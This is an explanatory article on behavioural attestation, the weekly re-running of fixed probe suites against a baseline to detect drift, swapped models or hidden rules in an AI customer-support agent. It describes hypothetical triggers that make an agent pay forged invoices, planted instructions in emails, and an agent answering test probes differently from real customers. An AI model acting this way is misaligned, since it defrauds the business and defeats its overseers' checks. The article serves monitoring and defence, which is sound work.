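# The limits of behavioural attestation: what a fixed probe suite can and cannot detect

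## What behavioural attestation is and how a fixed probe suite works

Behavioural attestation is a way of vouching for an AI system by checking that it still behaves as it did when someone approved it. At approval, the people responsible give the system a set of test inputs and record its answers. Later, perhaps every week, they repeat the same inputs. If the answers match, they can state that the system still behaves as it did, at least on those inputs. If the answers differ, they have a reason to investigate and perhaps withdraw approval.

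Such a check is needed because many organisations that use a large AI model do not run it themselves. They send requests to a model name through the provider's API (programming interface), and the provider decides which system answers them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts of that system: the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), standing instructions, document retrieval, misuse filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so anyone who had tested the model shortly before the update could not tell from the name whether their results still held.

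Providers' version labels are not enough to establish whether a model's behaviour has changed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, always with the same prompt and settings, and logged the configuration code that OpenAI attached to each response. The steadiest of the six, a dated snapshot that is supposed to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means, and a new code need not mean new behaviour, so users have to check the behaviour directly.

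### Attestation in general

Attestation is an older idea from computer security. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, sets out a common vocabulary for it. The system being checked, called the *attester*, supplies *evidence* about its own state. A *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values* according to a policy and issues a result. A *relying party* then acts on that result. For instance, a bank's server may refuse to transact with a machine that it does not know to be in a good state. A machine that fails can lose some of its privileges or go out of service until someone repairs it. One organisation can play several of these roles at once.

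Older documents call reference values "golden measurements", which suggests an exact match. Birkholz and colleagues allow any sort of comparison, which AI systems need because a language model may word the same answer differently on two runs. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice that a verifier can inform but only the relying party can make.

In behavioural attestation, the verifier compares a system's answers, which are the evidence, with its earlier answers, which are the reference values. The one real difference from hardware attestation is that the verifier gathers the evidence from outside by questioning the system, whereas in an ordinary device an internal component measures the software and typically signs the measurement. The method therefore works without the provider's help, but the evidence covers only what the questions test.

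### From approval to the weekly check

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as a customer-support agent. The agent has tools for reading customers' email, looking up orders and issuing refunds. The model belongs to an outside provider. The shop's security team uses 500 test inputs to approve the agent, then re-runs all 500 every week.

Each of these inputs is a *probe*, and the team records and compares the agent's answer to it. The 500 probes form the *probe suite*, which is *fixed* because the team does not renew it. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes one approach to choosing probes, in which an experimental tool called AgentTrust generates them from the agent's own declaration of what it can do. For a weather agent, some probes fall plainly within the declared scope (the weather in Paris) and some plainly outside it (schedule a meeting). Others are near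 misses, such as how much snow Boston got last winter, which sounds like a weather request but does not ask for current conditions. Red Hat reports that violations cluster at the near misses. A near miss for the support agent might be a customer who wants a refund for something bought at a different shop. The team would also include attacks it already knows about, such as an email with a planted instruction to pay the sender.

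The answers given at approval form the *baseline*, against which the team compares all later answers. The support agent's baseline has to include its refund calls as well as its replies, because an agent's replies may not show what it did. Red Hat, for example, describes an agent that politely declines a request outside its scope while its logs show that it called tools it had never declared. On record-keeping, Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026) describes a public probe library in which every run record contains the raw answer, a cryptographic hash (a short code that exposes any later edit to the answer) and a separate rating by a human, never by the system under test.

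A baseline can also preserve a mistake. If the agent already pays out on forged receipts when it is approved, and nobody notices, later checks will require it to keep doing so.

The clearest published account of the re-run and comparison is *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers tools that agents call. These are simpler than agents. The procedure records a bank of probes and answers when a platform admits a tool, at a point when the platform trusts it. Later it sends the tool a secret random sample of those probes and compares the new answers with the stored ones. After removing fields that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers, it scores the disagreement on each probe between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. If the average is small enough, the tool passes. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the platform has to decide what to do next.

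The *tolerance* defines "small enough" as a number, the largest change the check accepts without an alarm. Tightening the tolerance raises both the *false-alarm rate*, the probability that the check reports a change when there is none, and the *detection power*, the probability that it reports a change of a given kind and size when there is one. Statistical tests exist for balancing the two when answers vary from run to run.

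The last step is to issue, renew or withdraw the statement. A failed check need not end in withdrawal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that ties an agent's permissions to current evidence about it. In this scheme, a behavioural observation is candidate evidence and does not automatically trigger a withdrawal. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly proposes a graded response: closer monitoring or human review after a small shift, narrower access after a larger one, and suspension after a severe one. The shop might hold all refunds for human approval until someone has read the answers that changed. If the shop itself caused the change, for example by rewriting its returns policy, the team approves the agent again and records a new baseline.

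### Who would use it

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes one possible user of behavioural attestation, a regulator that certifies a model after extensive safety evaluation and can then reach it only through the API. Repeating the full evaluation every week would cost too much, so the regulator wants a cheaper way to check whether the deployed model still behaves like the certified one. The paper's proposed test needs hundreds of prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis add the case of an auditor who examines a model before release and then wants to know whether the public is getting the same one.

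A customer may also want to know whether a hosting company is serving the model it advertises. Several companies can offer the same openly released model, and any of them may serve a compressed or altered version under the original name. In this case the customer compares two providers instead of two dates, using a trusted copy of the model as the baseline.

Agent platforms face this problem with tools. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and choose among them by their written descriptions, which anyone can copy. Chen and colleagues re-probed the tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Of 59 tools, 7 gave answers that differed from those recorded earlier, even though the version numbers had not changed. These changes were not necessarily harmful, but they show that a version number is weak evidence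 of constant behaviour.

The shop belongs to another group, firms deciding whether an agent should keep its access. Their question, in the words of O'Reilly's essay, is "Does it still behave like the system that earned that access?" Checking a password or access token cannot settle this, because the credentials stay valid even if the agent's behaviour changes.

### Where the term comes from, and its other meaning

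Behavioural attestation grew out of a criticism of trusted computing, the branch of security that uses hardware to establish what software a machine is running. In ordinary remote attestation, the operating system signs a hash of a program and sends it to whoever asks. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) objected that cryptography "is good at certifying entities" but not behaviour. The hash identifies a program without showing how it will behave, so a buggy or malicious program can have a valid hash. And because users apply patches in any combination, the list of acceptable hashes becomes unmanageable.

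Their alternative was a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs the program, can inspect it, and attests to particular properties of it. Most of their examples depend on reading the program's code, which has labels and types that an analyst can use. A neural network's weights have nothing comparable. But one example is close to a probe suite. Before a project such as SETI@home gives a volunteer's computer any work, it could have the virtual machine run arithmetic test programs there and attest to the results.

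Later papers gave the idea a name. Zhang and Wang (2006), in *A behavior-based remote trust attestation model*, and Gu, Ding and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Driven Remote Attestation*, both referred to behaviour in their titles, the second in a subtitle about attesting a remote system "from behavioral aspect". The phrase "behavioral attestation" was in use by 2008, when Alam, Zhang and colleagues published *Model-based Behavioral Attestation*. Later that year, *Behavioral attestation for web services (BA4WS)* (2008) applied the idea to companies that exchange sensitive data. A written policy defines how a business partner's machine should behave, and attestation checks the machine against that policy. A probe suite instead checks a system against a record of what it once did. Such a record is easier to obtain than a policy but means less, because nobody has to have judged the recorded behaviour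 correct.

Some recent authors use the term for continuous monitoring of live actions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose it for AI agents on supercomputers. Their system intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system and checks them against declared limits on files, network connections, tools and running time. They call behavioural attestation "a fundamentally new concept", although the term already appeared in titles in 2008, and their declared limits are closer to the 2008 usage than probing is. O'Reilly's essay also uses the term for live monitoring, on the ground that a periodic audit cannot show whether an agent has gradually moved away from its approved behaviour. From here on, behavioural attestation means probing unless live monitoring is specified.

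### What it is not

*Cryptographic attestation* is signed proof, usually from secure hardware, of which weights and software are running, regardless of how they behave. It detects any change to the components it measures, including harmless ones, but unlike probing, it needs the provider's participation.

Behavioural attestation checks whether a system's behaviour still matches a baseline, whereas a safety evaluation checks whether the behaviour is good. Ristea and Mavroudis divide the claim that a system is safe into two parts. The first is that someone evaluated a certain configuration and found it safe, and the second is that the system now in use is that configuration. A match with the baseline is evidence only for the second part.

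Runtime monitoring examines real inputs and actions as they occur. It can catch behaviour that no one thought to test, but only once it is happening.

### Four things that may happen to the support agent

After approval, the shop's agent may *drift*. Drift is any change in the agent's behaviour since the baseline, whether or not it is intended and whether or not a probe detects it. For example, the provider might save money by putting a cheaper model behind the same name without telling the shop. The agent's replies then become blunter, and it misjudges refund claims that it used to get right, even though the shop has changed nothing.

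Or suppose an update adds a harmful rule: when an email has an invoice in one particular format attached, the agent pays the amount shown without checking the order. It handles all other mail as before. The invoice format is a *trigger*, a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent. Whether the weekly check can detect the rule depends on the suite's *coverage*, the share of relevant inputs on which a change in behaviour would alter the answer to at least one probe. Here, the relevant inputs are all the emails customers might send, and the shop has 500 probes.

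Someone may also invent a new way of talking the agent into a refund without anything about the agent changing. This is a *novel attack*, a kind that nobody designed the probe suite to test. The agent was just as vulnerable to it on the day of approval, so a comparison with that day would show no drift.

Finally, the agent may answer the probes differently from real mail. For example, it may be more cautious with them because they are tidier than what customers write, or because they all arrive from the same test account. Its answers can then match the baseline every week while customers get different ones. If the agent has done this from the start, the baseline itself is a poor record of how it treats customers.

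## Detecting drift: how today's answers are compared with the baseline

The simplest weekly check would compare every answer with the recorded one, word for word, and raise an alarm at any difference. With a language model, this would give the shop a false alarm nearly every week. Suppose each of the support agent's 500 probes has a 99% chance of returning exactly the recorded answer when the agent hasn't changed. The chance that all 500 match is then 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

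### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Token i has probability e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and when it is near 0 the software almost always picks the token with the highest z.

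Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that servers process requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When the researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the returned probabilities fluctuated around an average.

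Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured how often this changes the answers. He sent prompts that call for a one-word answer to 165 models, three times each at temperature 0. Within a single provider, 90.4% of the probes gave the same word every time. At that rate, about 48 of 500 probes would vary over three runs of an unchanged system. A support agent writes whole paragraphs, so its answers would probably vary more often.

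Providers add to the noise by running many configurations under one name. In the survey described earlier, Ristea and Mavroudis found between 37 and 223 configuration codes per model name, even with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. The most common code never accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. They argue that any behavioural test must tolerate this noise, and that it is enough to defeat methods that treat the distribution of answers as a stand-in for the model. Their survey supports the first claim better than the second, since they counted codes and did not measure how far the answers differed between them. Still, the shop has a good reason to record its baseline over several days, because a baseline recorded in one afternoon reflects only the configurations in service then.

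### Comparing two sets of answers

A *two-sample test* checks whether two collections of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Its starting assumption, the *null hypothesis*, is that the old and new answers come from the same distribution, meaning that every possible answer is as likely now as it was at approval. The team chooses a false-alarm rate, α, in advance, often 5%. The test raises an alarm only if a difference at least as large as the observed one would have a probability of α or less under the null hypothesis. Its power to detect a change depends on the size of the change, the number of answers, and what the test measures.

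In one probe, a customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline. At approval the team puts it to the agent 20 times, and the agent pays 4 times. This week it pays 11 times out of 20. To judge whether that rise is surprising, the team can use a *permutation test*, which pools the 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats the split thousands of times. The groups differ by seven or more payments in about 4.8% of the splits, so the rise just counts as a change at α = 5%. A rise from 4 to 10 would not have counted, so with samples this small the test can miss a large real change.

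Comparing free-text answers requires a measure of how different they are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It averages this count over pairs within the old set of answers, pairs within the new set, and pairs with one answer from each. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets should agree about as much as answers from the same set. The test statistic adds the two within-set averages and subtracts twice the between-set average, so a large value suggests a change. A shop using this test would have to put each probe to the agent several times, both at approval and at each later check, because a single answer doesn't show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

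Gao and colleagues tried the test on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt and α = 5%. They compared five original models with versions that stored the weights less precisely to save money (*quantisation*) or added a hidden statistical mark to their text. The median detection power was 77.4%. The mildest form of quantisation was much harder to detect than the others.

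They also retrained one model on computer code and tested it on the same Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Retraining tends to alter answers well outside the subject of the training, so a fixed probe suite can detect retraining on subjects its probes don't cover.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to smaller models under quantisation and found detection power below 20%, usually close to 5%. At 5%, the test does no better than raising alarms at random 5% of the time. The paper also found that the outputs of two instances of the same model could differ quite a lot, even at a reputable provider. The 77.4% figure therefore does not apply to every model and provider. The shop would have to measure the power of its own suite, for example by running the probes on a model it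 has deliberately altered.

### Testing every week

A test designed for a single use produces too many false alarms when used repeatedly. At α = 5%, a year of independent weekly tests has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. The same problem arises within a single week if the team checks the results after every batch of probes and stops as soon as it finds a difference.

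A *sequential* test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α no matter how often the team checks the results. Richter, He and colleagues, in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one around an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system has changed. For each prompt, the test gets one answer from the baseline model and one from the current model. A scoring program then gives each answer a *behaviour score* between 0 and 1, which might measure toxicity, for example. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.

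A small neural network, φ, then converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training on the scores from earlier prompts teaches it to give high numbers to scores typical of the baseline and low numbers to scores typical of the current model. The gambler's wealth W changes by this rule:

W(new) = W(old) × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance. If the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%, the test raises an alarm. Otherwise the test also trains φ on the new scores and moves on to the next prompt.

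The case where ε is 0 shows why this works. If the system has not changed, b and b′ come from the same distribution, so φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average and the gambler is playing a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. That bound covers the whole run, so the team can check the wealth after every prompt without raising the false-alarm rate. If the system has changed, φ can learn to distinguish the two sets of scores, and the wealth tends to grow. A steady gain of 1% per prompt multiplies the stake by 20 after about 300 prompts. A gain of 0.5% takes about 600 prompts, which is more than the shop's suite contains.

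The guarantee assumes that every pair of scores is new, which a fixed suite can violate. If the shop compared each week's answers with the same 500 recorded ones and carried the wealth forward, φ would already have been trained on the recorded scores, and the game would no longer be fair. The shop could instead start a new test each week with a stricter α. If α is 0.1% each week, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1,000, and the chance of a false alarm over the year is at most 5.2%. Alternatively, the shop could record enough answers at approval to use fresh ones every week.

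The tolerance works like a fee on every bet. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest gap, over all permitted networks, between the average of φ on the old scores and its average on the new ones. If this gap is at most ε, the fee cancels the gambler's advantage and the false-alarm guarantee holds.

The test may still miss changes slightly above the tolerance ε. For a distance D, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows on average by at most ln(1 + D) − ε per prompt. This bound is positive only when D exceeds e^ε − 1, which is about 0.0513 for a tolerance of 0.05. A change of 0.051 could therefore go undetected however long the test ran, and a change of 0.06 would typically take at least 360 prompts to detect. For this reason, the proof that the test eventually detects larger changes requires the gambler's expected gain to stay sufficiently positive.

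### How well the betting test worked

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They did this by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on unsafe answers, and saved ten altered versions of each. Their probes were a public collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. They scored the replies with Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

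With α = 5%, no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the altered versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, changing only the random seed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The shop has only a quarter as many probes, so its test should have less power to detect a change that small.

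They also compared the betting test with an ordinary two-sample test repeated after every batch. The repeated test gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, against 4.2% and 0% for the betting test. But each figure comes from 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms and 4.2% is one. The betting test's mathematical guarantee is a much better reason to prefer it than these results are.

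To look for side effects, the team also trained Llama 3 on five mixtures of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing computer code, and tested whether its toxicity had changed. At low tolerances, the test detected a change in all five versions every time. The largest rise in toxicity came from a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and rewording sentences. It was larger than the rise in a version deliberately trained to refuse less, which the researchers included for comparison.

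### What the score leaves out

A toxicity score measures only toxicity. If the support agent began to pay out on forged receipts but stayed polite, its toxicity scores would stay the same and the test's wealth would not grow, however many probes the shop used. Even if the probes included a forged receipt, the test would pass, although anyone who read the recorded answers would see the fault.

Changes can also cancel out, because the betting test pools the scores from all prompts and φ receives only the score, not the prompt. If the agent starts paying one kind of doubtful claim and stops paying another equally common kind, the pooled scores may look the same as before. Gao and colleagues avoid this by comparing answers prompt by prompt.

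The shop can reduce the problem by scoring several things at once, such as whether the agent paid, whether it checked the order, and how it addressed the customer. Richter and colleagues describe an extension to multiple scores, but it does not allow a separate tolerance for each. For separate tolerances, they suggest running several tests side by side with a stricter α. They also note that there is no good score yet for some of the behaviours that matter most, including deception and deliberate underperformance, and that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a rule that only a rare trigger activates.

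When no program can score the answers reliably, people have to read them, which is expensive. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a method in which a program predicts a label for every prompt and people label only a selection. The method corrects the average prediction using the program's error on each prompt people labelled, weighted to account for how likely that prompt was to be picked. The corrected estimates go into the same kind of betting test, again with the alarm at 1/α. The shop would read the refund decisions on which the program is least reliable instead of all 500.

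### What such tests have found in use

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) offering four of Meta's Llama models. They compared the answers with those from the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers; at a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for one or two of these. Some endpoints were further from the published model than a completely different model would have been.

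Bruckner got similar evidence in 2026 by asking models for one-word answers in four languages, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, each in its own way. Asked 30 times for a number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner measured the distance between answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common). The distance was typically 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between the answers of two different models.

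At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 one-word queries per check, the error rate was 10.6%. The genuine comparisons used answers collected over the same period, so these figures do not account for drift over months.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. He overstates this result when he says these pairs differ by more than two distinct models typically do. In one of his examples, the distance between GPT-4 as served by Microsoft's Azure and by OpenAI was 0.392, which is below the typical distance between different models. As he says, updated weights, openly declared quantisation or caching could explain such gaps without deception.

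Other researchers have made the checks cheap enough to run continuously. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which carry more information than the answer itself. Chauvin and colleagues send one letter, request one token, and apply a permutation test to the average log probabilities. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

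Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. The provider Fireworks had the highest rate of likely changes, at 2.2 per endpoint per year. However, only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets comparable accuracy from the answers alone by searching for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. The temperature formula shows why these prompts are sensitive to small changes. At a temperature of 0.01, a token that leads the other by 0.02 is chosen 88% of the time. If a tiny change in the weights reverses that lead, the same token is chosen only 12% of the time. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only the answers.

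A test sensitive enough to react to one training step, or to new server software, will raise many alarms about changes that no customer would notice. Settings can also have a large effect. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 41 models using one answer per prompt and found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more than replacing the model with a relative from the same family. Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces the sampling noise but cannot remove the effect of the settings. The shop should therefore keep its own settings fixed between checks and treat an alarm as a reason to look for the cause.

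### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance filters out changes too small to matter, and someone has to choose its size. Richter and colleagues suggest basing it on a variation that the auditor already accepts. In one experiment, they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, measured how far its toxicity scores moved, and used that distance, 0.0038, as the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05 may be strict in one set-up and lax in another, because the estimated distance can depend on the number of prompts. For some of the altered models, it kept rising as the researchers used more prompts, up to the full collection.

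In two translation experiments, the researchers set the tolerance to the distance by which a model's translation scores moved when its prompt included a few worked examples. For the small Llama 3 this was about 0.007, and the test told it apart from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. Worked examples changed the large Llama 3's scores much more, so its tolerance was 0.06. The test then found no significant difference between that model and Aya 23 35B with up to 600 prompts, even though the two come from different companies. Accepting that swap may be reasonable if only translation quality matters, but the pass would be no evidence that the same model is still running.

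### Slow drift and faulty baselines

Suppose the shop sets a tolerance of 0.05, and the agent moves by 0.01 every week in the same direction, perhaps becoming slightly more willing to accept late refund claims with each update. Its distance from the answers recorded at approval is 0.05 in week five, which is still within the tolerance, and 0.06 in week six, which exceeds it. The alarm may take another week or two, because 0.06 is hard to distinguish from 0.05 with only 500 probes.

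Now suppose the shop replaces the baseline with the latest answers after every successful check. Each comparison then covers only one week's movement, 0.01, so the drift never triggers an alarm. After half a year, the agent has passed 26 checks but is 0.26 away from the behaviour the shop approved, more than five times the tolerance. Each pass is correct for its own week, but together they are not evidence that the agent still behaves as approved.

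The obvious remedy is to keep the original baseline, but baselines go out of date. Bruckner notes that fingerprints drift as providers update their models, so users must refresh the reference. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead freeze their reference once they have collected it. The two positions are compatible if the shop replaces the baseline only when it approves the agent again. When the provider announces a new model, the shop should re-evaluate the agent and record new answers. It should not replace the baseline just because a check passed, since a pass means only that the change was within the tolerance. The shop can also compare each week's answers with last week's to help date a sudden change, as long as it keeps comparing them with the original baseline.

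Keeping the original baseline will not help detect a fault the agent already had at approval, such as paying out on forged receipts. Even if one of the 500 probes contains a forged receipt, the agent pays now as it did then. Because its behaviour has not changed, the null hypothesis is true, and a well-designed test will pass the agent at least 95% of the time. Adding probes or tightening the tolerance will not change that. If the provider later repairs the fault, the agent's answers will differ from the baseline and may set off the alarm, and someone in a hurry might then ask the provider to undo the repair.

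The methods described here all take the reference as given. Wang and colleagues accept the identity of the reference model when they collect its answers, and Bruckner requires a deployment that the user already trusts. The methods differ in where the reference comes from. A customer who had begun a weekly record on one of the eleven deviating Llama endpoints would have stored the deviation as normal and seen no change. Gao and colleagues found the deviations because their reference came from Meta's published weights. An independent reference can expose a provider that was serving the wrong model from the start, but it cannot reveal a fault in the published model itself. Only an evaluation of the recorded answers can find such a fault.

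### The swapped model

The comparison works best when the provider quietly puts a cheaper model behind the name that the shop uses. A different model answers almost everything differently, so the shop does not need to guess in advance where the difference will appear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with 13 models, the test had 100% power to detect swaps, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75%, for example between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

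A provider looking to save money might well choose a swap within a family. A lasting swap gives the shop a new chance to catch it every week. If the weekly results were independent, a test with 75% power would miss the swap four weeks in a row only 0.4% of the time. The weeks share a baseline, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The agent in the example has also become blunter and now misjudges refund claims, so its score for refund decisions should change as well as its wording.

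Wang and colleagues identified the models behind coding agents from the agents' actions, such as whether they checked their edits and how they reacted to a temporary failure. When the model was one of 24 for which the researchers had a reference, they named it correctly in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the software around the model. When some models had no reference, balanced accuracy fell to about 80%. This suggests that the shop may be able to detect a swap from its record of order look-ups and refunds, even if the provider's instructions keep the tone of the replies the same.

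A provider can make the swap harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed to catch this. It divides the logarithm of 1/δ by the product of the share of requests diverted and the chance that a diverted answer is recognisable as the substitute's, where δ is the acceptable chance of a miss. If the provider diverts one request in ten, and one diverted answer in five is recognisable, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 150 queries, so the shop's 500 probes are enough. If the provider diverts one request in a hundred, it takes about 1,500 queries, or three runs of the suite. The calculation assumes that the provider treats probes like any other request.

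## Why a change that no probe touches goes unseen

A swapped model changes almost every answer, so it hardly matters which 500 probes the shop chose. The invoice rule affects only emails with an invoice in one format. If none of the 500 probes has such an invoice attached, the weekly check cannot detect the rule, even with a better statistical test.

The verdict depends only on the agent's answers to the probes. A change that affects only other inputs doesn't alter those answers, so it doesn't alter the verdict.

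A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the answers to a probe are "as they were" only if every possible answer is exactly as likely as before. The check then raises an alarm about the altered agent just as often as it would about an unaltered one, so its detection power equals its false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, the shop has a 5% chance of an alarm each week, and any alarm would be unrelated to invoices. Running each probe a thousand times would only establish more precisely that the answers to the probes have not changed.

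Coverage therefore depends on the change as well as on the suite. The same 500 probes cover nearly everything when the provider swaps the model, but almost nothing when it adds a rule this narrow, because each probe's result then applies only to emails of the same kind.

The argument does not apply to a team that also looks at its payment records, because the verdict then no longer depends on the probes alone. It also fails if the change affects inputs unrelated to the trigger.

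### The chance of hitting the trigger

Suppose the team had drawn its probes at random from the emails customers send. Let ε be the share of those emails that contain the trigger. One random email misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, and m independent ones all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one probe hits it is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^m

If one email in 10,000 has an invoice in the dangerous format, ε is 0.0001. With 500 probes, the chance that at least one has such an invoice is 1 − 0.9999^500, or 4.9%.

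To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the shop would need about 30,000 probes. The number needed is approximately m = ln(1/η)/ε, where η is the acceptable chance of a miss and ε is the chance that a single probe hits the change. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this formula and the average number of probes to the first hit, 1/ε, which is 10,000 here. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% would take another 16,000 probes.

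| Share of emails with the trigger | Chance that 500 random probes hit it | Chance that 500 fresh probes a week hit it within a year | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 93% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 23% | about 300,000 |

Re-running the suite does not improve these odds, because the team draws the probes only once. If none of the 500 probes is an invoice in the dangerous format, running them every week won't change that. After a year the shop has asked the agent 26,000 questions, and the chance that any of them hit the trigger is still 4.9%. If the team drew 500 new random probes every week, the chance over the same year would be 93%.

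Fresh probes are harder to use because they have no recorded answers to match. The shop could record answers to 26,000 probes at approval and use a different 500 each week. Or it could ask someone to judge the new answers against its returns policy, but that would be an evaluation, not a comparison with the baseline.

Even if only one email in 10,000 contains the trigger, a shop that receives 2,000 emails a day would get one with the trigger every five days, or 73 a year. That figure counts only customers who happen to use the format. Someone who knows about the rule can send as many such invoices as they like.

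### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the team draws its probes at random from the emails the agent will actually receive, but few suites are built that way. People usually write probes or generate them from a description of the agent's purpose, and the formula then can't give the chance of detection. A designer who thinks of testing unusual invoices might find the rule with a single probe, but if nobody thinks of testing attachments, the suite has no chance of finding a rule that depends on them, however many probes it contains. Sampling real emails avoids this dependence on what designers think of, but a sample from last spring can't include kinds of email that customers started sending later.

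The formula also assumes that every hit produces a visible change. If the agent paid only half of the invoices in the dangerous format, the shop would have to replace ε with ε/2. The chance of seeing a payment would fall from 4.9% to about 2.5%, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 60,000 probes.

Even a visible change may not raise an alarm. If the shop averages the disagreement over all its probes, as Chen and colleagues do for tools, a single wrong payment among 500 moves the average by at most 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.05, more than 25 answers would have to change completely before the check failed. The 4.9% is therefore the chance that the record contains evidence of the rule, and the chance that this evidence raises an alarm may be much lower. The shop can narrow this gap by also raising an alarm for any unauthorised payment, whatever the average.

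### Rare in testing, common in use

So far ε has described both the probes and the customers' emails. Srivastava's preprint uses ε only for the probability that a test input contains the trigger, and δ for the probability that an input in real use does. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains little snow. For a driver who lives in a snowy region, δ is close to 1, even if nobody intended this. In the shop's case, fraudsters might share the invoice format until one email in five contains it. Then δ would be 0.2, although ε was 1/10,000 when the team drew its probes.

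Srivastava asks how accurately a tester can estimate an agent's risk in real use, meaning its average loss per input on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. A safe agent and one with the hidden rule then differ in risk by at least δL. If a wrongly paid invoice counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the safe agent's risk is 0 and the altered agent's is 0.2.

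Now a tester draws m random inputs, reads the answers and names a figure for the risk. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the inputs contains the trigger, and both agents answer in the same way. The tester then has to name the same figure for both, and no figure is close to both 0 and 0.2. Srivastava turns this into a bound using Le Cam's two-point method, a standard way to show that the data cannot separate two possibilities. For any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two agents is at least

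(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With δ = 0.2, L = 1, m = 500 and ε = 1/10,000, the bound is 0.05 × 0.951, or about 0.048. This is conservative, and a tighter version of the proof would give about 0.095. A tester who cannot tell the agents apart does best to guess 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 in either case.

With 30,000 random probes, the bound falls to 0.0025. With 500 probes, the bound grows in proportion to δ. The probes contain no information about δ because they come from the test inputs, not from the inputs fraudsters will send next year.

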